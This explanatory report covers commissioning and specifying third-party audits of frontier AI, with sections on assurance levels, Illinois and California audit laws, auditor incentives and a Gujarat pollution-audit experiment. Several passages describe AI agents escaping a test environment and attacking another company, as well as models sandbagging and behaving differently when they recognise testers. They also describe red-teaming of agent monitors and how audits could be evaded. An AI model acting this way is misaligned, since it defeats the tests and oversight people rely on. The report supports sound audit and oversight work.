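# Commissioning and specifying third-party audits of frontier AI systems

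## What a third-party audit is and who takes part in one

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside party checks stated claims about the system, or about the company that built it, against stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Other industries have long relied on such checks. Accountants audit company accounts, and independent laboratories test the batteries in household appliances. The practice is young in AI. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

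Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both from 2026, meet this definition. A Waymo self-driving car does not, however well it drives, because it is not a general-purpose system. The threshold moves as the best systems improve, so a model can leave the frontier without changing.

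Other definitions are based on the computing power used in training. The UK government's AI Security Institute chose systems to test partly that way in its first year, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concedes that the method could miss risky ones. In this field, a developer is a company that trains a frontier model or substantially extends one, so a bank that builds a customer-service tool on somebody else's model is not a developer.

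### Audits, evaluations and other kinds of outside work

An audit checks what is usually called a safety claim, a statement about a system or practice that is precise enough for evidence to count for or against it. "Our model is safe" is too vague to qualify. A better example comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. After METR examined the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) in use inside four large developers, its *Progress Report* (2026) stated that those agents could not hide a large unauthorised deployment from an active investigation by the company. That statement may be wrong, but it qualifies as a safety claim because one can describe the evidence that would refute it.

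METR also carried out what Brundage and colleagues count among the first frontier AI audits. In October 2025, it published an external review of a report Anthropic had written on the risk that its own models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues place the review at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust.

An evaluation is narrower. It is a test, or a set of tests, of a model's abilities or behaviour, such as the one METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, which METR's *Updates* list. An evaluation can establish that a model completes a certain kind of task. Whether the developer's precautions suffice for a model with that ability is a further question, and an auditor who wants to answer it will also need documents and interviews with staff. (Brundage and colleagues stretch the word "evaluation"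 to cover analysis of the company as well, which can confuse a reader who moves between sources.)

In a red-team exercise, skilled people act as attackers. One METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. A red team succeeds when it finds a way in, and it doesn't have to assess the system as a whole.

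A certifier checks a product against a fixed, published standard and gives it a mark or a pass if it meets that standard. Underwriters Laboratories does this for consumer goods, and manufacturers pay for its mark because customers avoid products without one. In its first year, the AI Security Institute judged that the science was too young for tests to certify any AI system as safe. Test methods have improved since then, but certification still requires a standard, and according to Krywko, nobody has written one for frontier audits.

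Finally, a consultancy job produces advice for a client. METR, for example, has a contract to help the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. The client need not follow the advice, and no outside reader relies on a conclusion. METR has thus done every job on this list except certification, so a reader can infer very little from a supplier's name on a document about which job it did.

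### The four roles

In every audit, a commissioner appoints the auditor and sets the task, a payer bears the cost, and the auditor does the work. The reader of the report uses it to decide whether to buy the system, insure it, invest in its maker or let it onto the market. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes corporate customers, insurers and investors as likely sources of pressure for audits, because they all carry risks they cannot inspect themselves.

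When a developer hires its own auditor, it commissions the audit, pays for it and is usually the first to read the report. It chooses when the audit takes place, which claims to examine and what the auditor may see, and often whether anyone else will see the result. An insurer or a member of the public who reads the report had no say in these choices. Brundage and colleagues found that developers and outside assessors typically work under confidential, one-off contracts, and that the documents companies publish with new models sometimes don't name the assessors. UA.News reports that the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, for example, carries out narrow reviews at Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish them.

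Other arrangements pull the roles apart to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Commissioner | Payer | Auditor | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires a testing firm | Developer | Developer | Testing firm | Developer, then others if it agrees |
| METR reviews a developer's risk report | Developer and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, with free model use from developers | METR | Developer and public |
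| Government institute tests a model before release | Government | Taxpayers | The institute | Government, developer, sometimes the public |
| Insurer makes an audit a condition of cover (hypothetical) | Insurer | Developer or insurer | Testing firm | Insurer |

The developer is involved in every row of the table. Even a government institute, which the developer does not pay, needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Several arrangements take control of the auditor's payment away from the developer, but the auditor still depends on the developer's cooperation.

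### Who supplies audits

METR, the best-documented supplier, is small. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that it had 30 people in April 2026, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported around 35 in September. Its funding has grown much faster than its staff. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months.

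METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Even if all 35 employees earned that much, pay would total less than $18 million a year, and the new commitments would cover four years of it. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the shortage is of talent rather than money, and these figures support her claim.

METR's money comes from foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from the European contract. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Developers meter use of their models in tokens, so the companies are in effect waiving a charge.

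Apollo Research started in 2023 and specialises in AI systems that scheme against their users or developers. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Lists of non-profits often include it, but that label is now out of date. It also said it was setting up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. The company says it has adopted governance rules to protect its mission, but a commissioner would still want to know whether the developer under audit is a customer for the software.

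Transluce is an independent non-profit laboratory led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after seven years at OpenAI, works on audit standards but does not conduct audits. According to Kahn, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year with all costs included, which gives an indication of what expertise costs.

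Commercial participants include specialist security firms such as Irregular. Brundage and colleagues cite its August 2025 evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. The large accounting and consultancy firms are mostly potential participants. Brundage told Kahn that existing audit, assurance and testing firms could move into the business. He imagines mixed teams with people from an audit firm, a firm that tests computer security by attacking it, a safety non-profit and perhaps an academic.

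The British and US governments have their own testers, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Security Institute has been building its team since November 2023, and by the end of its first year described it as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. The British institute is also listed as a METR donor, so one supplier in this small market partly funds another.

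These organisations may be too small. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that any role without one goes unaudited. By that standard, a body of 35 people could not audit a whole frontier developer, and would have to limit itself to a few claims or borrow staff.

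### Why a clean report is hard to interpret

Suppose an auditor reports that a particular series of prompts gets a model to write working ransomware. The developer, a government institute, or a rival auditor with access can check the finding by running the same prompts on the same model. The check has limits, since models vary from one run to the next and the parties may disagree about how much the fault matters.

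If an auditor reports no serious fault (a clean report), other people have no finding to reproduce. The system may be sound, the auditor may have searched badly, or the auditor may have found a fault and concealed it, perhaps by describing it so mildly that no reader noticed.

In a hypothetical set of 100 audited systems, 40 have a serious fault. The auditor finds the fault in 20 of them and reports it in 16. Readers therefore receive 16 reports of faults, all of which can be checked, and 84 clean reports. The clean reports cover 60 sound systems, 20 with faults the auditor missed and 4 with faults the auditor suppressed. Nearly three in ten clean reports thus cover a faulty system, and readers cannot tell these reports from the rest. The proportion depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of real faults that an auditor finds, which a commissioner can estimate only through extra work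 such as planting known faults.

One reason an honest auditor can miss a fault is that they tested only one checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked another company. Apollo Research argued that September that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the underlying problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers the deeper, access-based assessments it recommended. Even so, a test of one version of a model is weak evidence about another.

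Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. The AI Security Institute lists common methods, including better prompts, extra training on the task, software tools for the model to use, and the removal of safeguards. A determined criminal may put more effort into elicitation than the auditor did. In its first year, the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit a model's full abilities.

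Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Transluce published a closely related result in August 2026. Its researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when they believed the user worked at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Steinhardt told Krywko that newer ones no longer do. Auditors are also a recognisable sort of user, so models may behave differently with them too.

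Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model may do it without being trained to, or somebody may have trained it to fail.

A reader who sees only the report cannot tell whether any of this happened, and often the commissioner cannot either. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

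A car owner at least wants a good repair, whereas a developer close to a launch date may be quite happy with a careless audit. A careless auditor can deliver the same clean report as a careful one, and will be quicker and cheaper. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to win customers for careful developers, which would favour careful auditors. But customers can reward credible audits only if they can recognise them, which is difficult because audits are a credence good.

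Auditors may also stay silent because of capture, which is the loss of independence through money, access, career prospects or familiarity. An auditor who hopes to be invited back may soften the wording of a report without lying. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI also have only a few large potential clients.

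Suppliers differ on which donations they accept. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, while AVERI has accepted gifts from current and former non-executive employees. Conflicts of interest over careers are harder to prevent. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explained that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at the laboratories, so it competes with them directly for staff. People who could work for either an auditor or a laboratory have a reason to stay on good terms with both.

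Auditors' familiarity with the companies they assess became a practical concern in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began to allow embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer for a period with access to its systems and staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agrees that an auditor who joins the Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise the company. But he also says that auditors need access to people most of all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. They could probably not get that access without spending time with the staff.

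## Deciding what the audit is for and how deep it must go

Before choosing an auditor, the commissioner has to name the decision the audit will inform. A developer may be deciding whether to release a model, let its own staff use it, or continue training it. A regulator wants to know whether a company has obeyed the law. An insurer has to decide whether to cover the company and at what price.

These decisions need different evidence. For a release, the auditor has to examine the version that customers will get, both with and without its safeguards, since safeguards can fail. Internal use often begins before release, and its danger depends partly on what the model can reach through the company's own systems. An audit of the finished model comes too late to affect a decision about further training. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the company's conduct with a legal text, and a company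 can comply with a weak law while building something dangerous. Insurers need to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI harms, and they hope audits will supply the standardised figures that underwriters need.

The commissioner also has to ask who will rely on the report. A developer's safety team can act on a list of technical faults, but a hospital that wants to build on the model probably can't, and needs a conclusion it can use without repeating the audit. Brundage and colleagues think the report could also help such a customer show that it had taken reasonable care if it were sued after an accident.

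It also helps to write down in advance which results would change the decision. If none would, the audit is for show. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's two new audit laws, worries that companies will test their models to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems.

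### How many faults the auditor must find

Once the commissioner knows what would change the decision, it can work out how thorough the audit has to be. Let *p* be the chance of a serious fault before the audit, and *r* the share of real faults that the auditor both finds and reports. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance that a system with a clean report is faulty is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

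An insurer (all figures are invented) thinks 40 per cent of systems like the one in front of it have a serious fault. It will offer cover only if that chance falls to 20 per cent. Its auditor reports 16 of every 40 real faults, so *r* is 0.4, and a clean report lowers the chance to about 29 per cent. The insurer will therefore refuse cover whether or not the auditor finds a fault, so the audit it paid for cannot change its decision.

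To bring the chance down to a threshold *t*, the auditor needs an *r* of at least (*p* − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *t*)). For the insurer, that is 0.625, which means finding and reporting 25 of every 40 faults. Getting the chance down to 5 per cent would require the auditor to find and report 92 per cent of them. A reader who tolerates less risk can therefore need a much better audit of the same model.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

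The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In its report, the Forum takes the developer's point of view and assumes the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look.

In an assessment for confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum says this often exposes mistakes, partly because small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score. They may instead review the design of the tests and ask, for example, whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Or they may look for weak steps in the developer's argument from its test results to its conclusion that the model is safe.

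The Forum is fairly open about the gaps. A reviewer who sees only the design of a test will not notice that the developer ran it badly. A reviewer who sees only documents learns how the safeguards should work, which may not be how they do work. All forms of confirmation also stay within the developer's framework, so if the developer never tested for some danger, a good reviewer may point this out, but there will still be no test result.

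An assessment for robustness can fill that gap. Outside assessors choose their own methods, which may include attacks on the model's safeguards. They learn something about the model that the developer may not know, but not whether the developer ran its own tests properly or followed its own release rules. The Forum also admits that results from different assessors are hard to compare because there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities.

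Supplementation means that the developer brings in expertise or labour it lacks, for example by hiring a biologist to design a test of laboratory skills. The Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims. It may be very useful, but it is an audit only if someone checks a claim and reaches a conclusion. When a developer's documents name an outside expert, readers should check which kind of work the expert did.

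The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that robustness work becomes more useful as a model gets close. This would save scarce auditors for the models that need them. But the developer estimates the distance to the threshold from its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will order too light a check. An insurer or a regulator should therefore want some robustness work even when the developer reports a comfortable margin.

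### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's depth has to be decided separately from its purpose. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
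| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, training data and safety decisions | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

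At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring conflicts between a company's policies and its other documents. The auditor takes the company's word for most other things, and can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal and differences between what the company writes and what it does. The result provides little information about the company beyond the one system, and it goes out of date quickly.

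An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, uses the model's internal workings to look for sandbagging, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers receive. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a company that trained a model in secret could pass.

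At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system or decision. The company must also account for its computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. Brundage and colleagues think this would catch most concealment. A company could still defeat it by tampering with the monitoring equipment, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

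AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification and assumes a rich, determined company that cheats whenever it can. Several teams work independently of one another, inspectors arrive unannounced, and engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on safety standards. Even with these measures, a company might cheat in a way nobody had foreseen.

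They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they would count a developer among the most advanced if, in the past year, it had produced a system within three months of the best. They do not say who should have AAL-3 or AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of fault that each level can reveal but give no detection rates, so the insurer that needs an audit to find 25 of every 40 faults cannot look up which level would do so. The lists are more useful for ruling audits out. If a reader's main worry is a secret training run, for example, an AAL-2 audit will not help, however well the auditor carries it out.

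### Whether anyone can deliver the upper levels

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and the dates they gave for achieving these levels depended on large investments starting soon. Some funding has since arrived. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing all six developers in the White House agreement would cost $30 million a year, less than half of what METR raised in six months.

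The other requirements are harder to meet. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, the auditors must be accredited, and an oversight body must be able to read the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that an accreditation programme be created. No American state regulated who may carry out AI audits until California did in September, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), and California has not yet designated any auditors under the new law.

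Some of the technology is also immature. An auditor may want to keep its tests secret from the developer while the developer keeps its model secret from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried doing this with protected areas of a chip, but as of January they had tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

METR's researchers inside Anthropic now have the same access as employees, which brings them closer to AAL-3 than outsiders were in January. But an AAL-3 auditor can demand to see any document or question any decision, which an employee usually can't. A commissioner can therefore buy an AAL-1 audit today. It can probably buy the methods of AAL-2 too, but not from an accredited auditor, which AAL-2 also requires. Anyone who offers AAL-3 or AAL-4 should have to explain how they meet the requirements that current audits don't.

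### Auditing the model or the company

AAL-1 is mostly an audit of one system, while the higher levels increasingly cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues prefer to audit the whole company because they worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its public service well, with good authentication and monitoring for abuse, but protects its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) much less well. An audit of the public service alone would go smoothly, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at a company's models, computing hardware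 and governance together.

The Hugging Face incident, which happened after they wrote, strengthens their argument. An auditor who looked only at the products OpenAI sold would have had no reason to examine the test environment its agents escaped from.

Still, a model audit has the advantage that another auditor can rerun its tests. Much of a company audit consists of interviews and judgements about a sample of records, which are harder to repeat. A company audit also requires more kinds of expertise. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has written guidelines with colleagues. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the guidelines call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and for a look at the incentives inside the company.

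An update can make a finding about a model obsolete within days, whereas a company's governance changes slowly enough that Brundage and colleagues propose a deep review once or twice a year. For a release decision, it may be enough to audit the model and check that the company releases the same version. Decisions about internal use need a wider audit, because the surrounding systems and the staff who control them are part of the risk.

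### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to undergo regular audits. Similar laws in California and New York do not require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026.

The Illinois audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. The computing threshold is fixed, so a model can fall far behind the best and still count as a frontier model in Illinois. A laboratory with a very powerful model but little revenue would not need an audit.

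Each such developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and have no financial interest in the developer. The state does not choose or approve the auditor.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

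The auditor mostly checks whether the company keeps its own promises. The Act requires the developer to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set them, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a developer whose model regularly caused smaller harms.

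Several important terms in the Act are vague. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko reported that nobody has yet written a standard for a rigorous frontier audit. The auditor must also say whether the developer has "substantially complied", which the Act does not define. The Act sets no minimum duration or assurance level. These gaps leave the legal minimum unclear, and O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment simply to meet a legal requirement.

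The Illinois Act calls for an audit of whether a company follows its written framework. By Brundage and colleagues' account, an AAL-1 audit cannot detect a difference between documents and practice, so AAL-2 is the lowest level that fits. A developer should therefore budget at least $1 million and several months of work.

### California, New York and Europe

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require developers to use them. As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) states that no developer has to undergo an audit as a condition of operating in the state. It requires a state agency to set criteria for designating expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. The agency must consider the auditors' technical expertise and independence, and must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

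AB 1405 applies more widely. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. According to Mondaq, to register, an auditor must list its services, qualifications and the laws it audits against, and submit a standard operating procedure. It must keep its reports for at least ten years.

Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought parts of this forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reported that his executive order of 18 September requires the criteria for expert auditors by 1 May 2027 and key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Until the criteria appear, nobody can say what a designated auditor will check a model against. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, so neither specifies how often they should have one.

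SB 813 does give developers a modest reason to buy an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. Under an earlier, much more generous version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier. Under the weaker rule, lawyers can still argue about how good the audit was, so a careful audit should help the developer more than a careless one.

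Morrison Foerster explains that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they manage risk, but not to undergo an annual outside audit. The act's definitions and thresholds are close to those in Illinois's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Many developers will therefore have to publish similar documents in both states, but only Illinois will require them to pay an outside auditor to check whether the documents are true.

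Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models as part of the risk assessment. Each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

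The code allows two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators. A signatory may do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one whose safety it has already established. It may also do without them if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are so scarce. Satisfying the code would give a signatory only part of what it needs in Illinois, where the auditor must assess the company's internal controls.

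### Washington and the next round of bills

Federal commitments are much weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can take a signatory to court for choosing an undemanding audit or for not having one.

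The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported it, and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called for a committee vote in September. The bill was still at an early stage at that point. Illinois's SB 315 already allows the state to let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own if Congress passes audit requirements at least as strict.

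The audit duty in Illinois does not start until 2028, and whether anything binding comes sooner may depend on California. Preparations will take place in 2027, which Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) would be "the year of the AI audit".

On 18 November, Newsom published the recommendations of the expert group he had convened, which Random Lengths News describes in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The group wants the state to set minimum safety standards and to require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. This would go beyond Illinois in two ways. Auditors would use a standard that the company had not written itself, and they would start work while a model was still in training, when their findings could affect the decision to continue.

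The group also wants California to license auditors and to withdraw the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. None of these proposals is law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

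## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

Whoever can replace an auditor has some influence over what the auditor reports, even if neither mentions it. It therefore matters whether the state assigns auditors or developers choose their own, as they will in Illinois.

### How an auditor comes to depend on a developer

Suppose a small testing firm wins a $1 million contract to audit a developer. The fee gives the firm a reason to please the developer, but only a weak one if it is paid in advance and nonrefundable. The prospect of renewal is a stronger reason, because the developer will need another audit next year, and by then the firm will have hired people it can't keep without the work.

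The audit firm also comes to depend on the developer for early access to new models. Its researchers want that access, and other customers hire the firm partly because of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize their access to future models.

The audit firm's staff have interests of their own. An engineer on the audit team may hope to work for the developer, or may have worked there and still own shares. If she holds $2 million in shares and a damaging report would cut their price by 5 per cent, publication would cost her $100,000. If she were auditing one of the developer's competitors instead, a damaging report might raise the value of her shares.

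Finally, the firm may also sell the developer other things, such as monitoring software or advice. That business can easily be worth more than the audit, and the firm may then treat the audit as a way to keep a good customer.

None of this has to be deliberate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that is right, an auditor may become biased toward its client without noticing.

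### When honest reporting pays

Still, it helps to treat the auditor's decision as a calculation, because this shows what a commissioner can change. Suppose the auditor has found a serious fault. If it stays silent, there is a chance *x* that somebody will expose it later, which would cost it a penalty *F* in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. If it reports the fault, its chance of losing the client rises by *c*, and the client's future work is worth *V*. Honest reporting pays if

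*xF* > *cV*.

In an illustrative case, an auditor who conceals a fault has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed and facing a $20 million penalty, so staying silent has an expected cost of $1 million. Reporting the fault adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing a client whose future work is worth $8 million, an expected cost of $4 million. The auditor therefore does better financially by staying silent. Reporting has the lower expected cost only if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, for example, staying silent would have an expected cost of $6 million.

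A commissioner could raise the penalty instead, but at a 5 per cent chance of exposure it would have to exceed $80 million, more than METR raised in its best six months. An auditor can't pay more than it has, so enormous fines do little to deter small auditors.

The commissioner can also take the renewal decision away from the developer. If reporting the fault raised the auditor's chance of losing the work by less than 12.5 percentage points, even a 5 per cent chance of being exposed for hiding it would make reporting it the better choice.

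The formula assumes that the auditor has found the fault, and leaves out how hard the auditor searched. An auditor who doesn't search has nothing to conceal, and will probably be punished less severely if the fault is discovered later, because carelessness is a lesser offence than a cover-up. A commissioner therefore has to give auditors a reason to search, as well as remove their reasons to hide what they find.

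### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to do both comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. They concluded that auditors often failed to take all the measurements.

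Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that they judged to be subject to the rule. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the existing one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.

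Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the second measurement, whereas a bounty for each fault would have rewarded them for reporting problems at the plant.

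The researchers also back-checked some of the plants that had stayed in the old system, without telling the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

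The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings, but did not end the cheating. For suspended particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting better auditors.

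Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of lower water pollution. Part of that gap came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

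The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them. An honest audit of an AI developer will also need a reader prepared to act on its findings.

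It is hard to tell which of the reforms caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them as a package and their sample was too small to test each one separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, a central fund wouldn't stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Without back-checks, auditors might keep the higher pay without doing better audits.

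Two comparisons hint at the separate effects of the package's parts. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the package as a whole.

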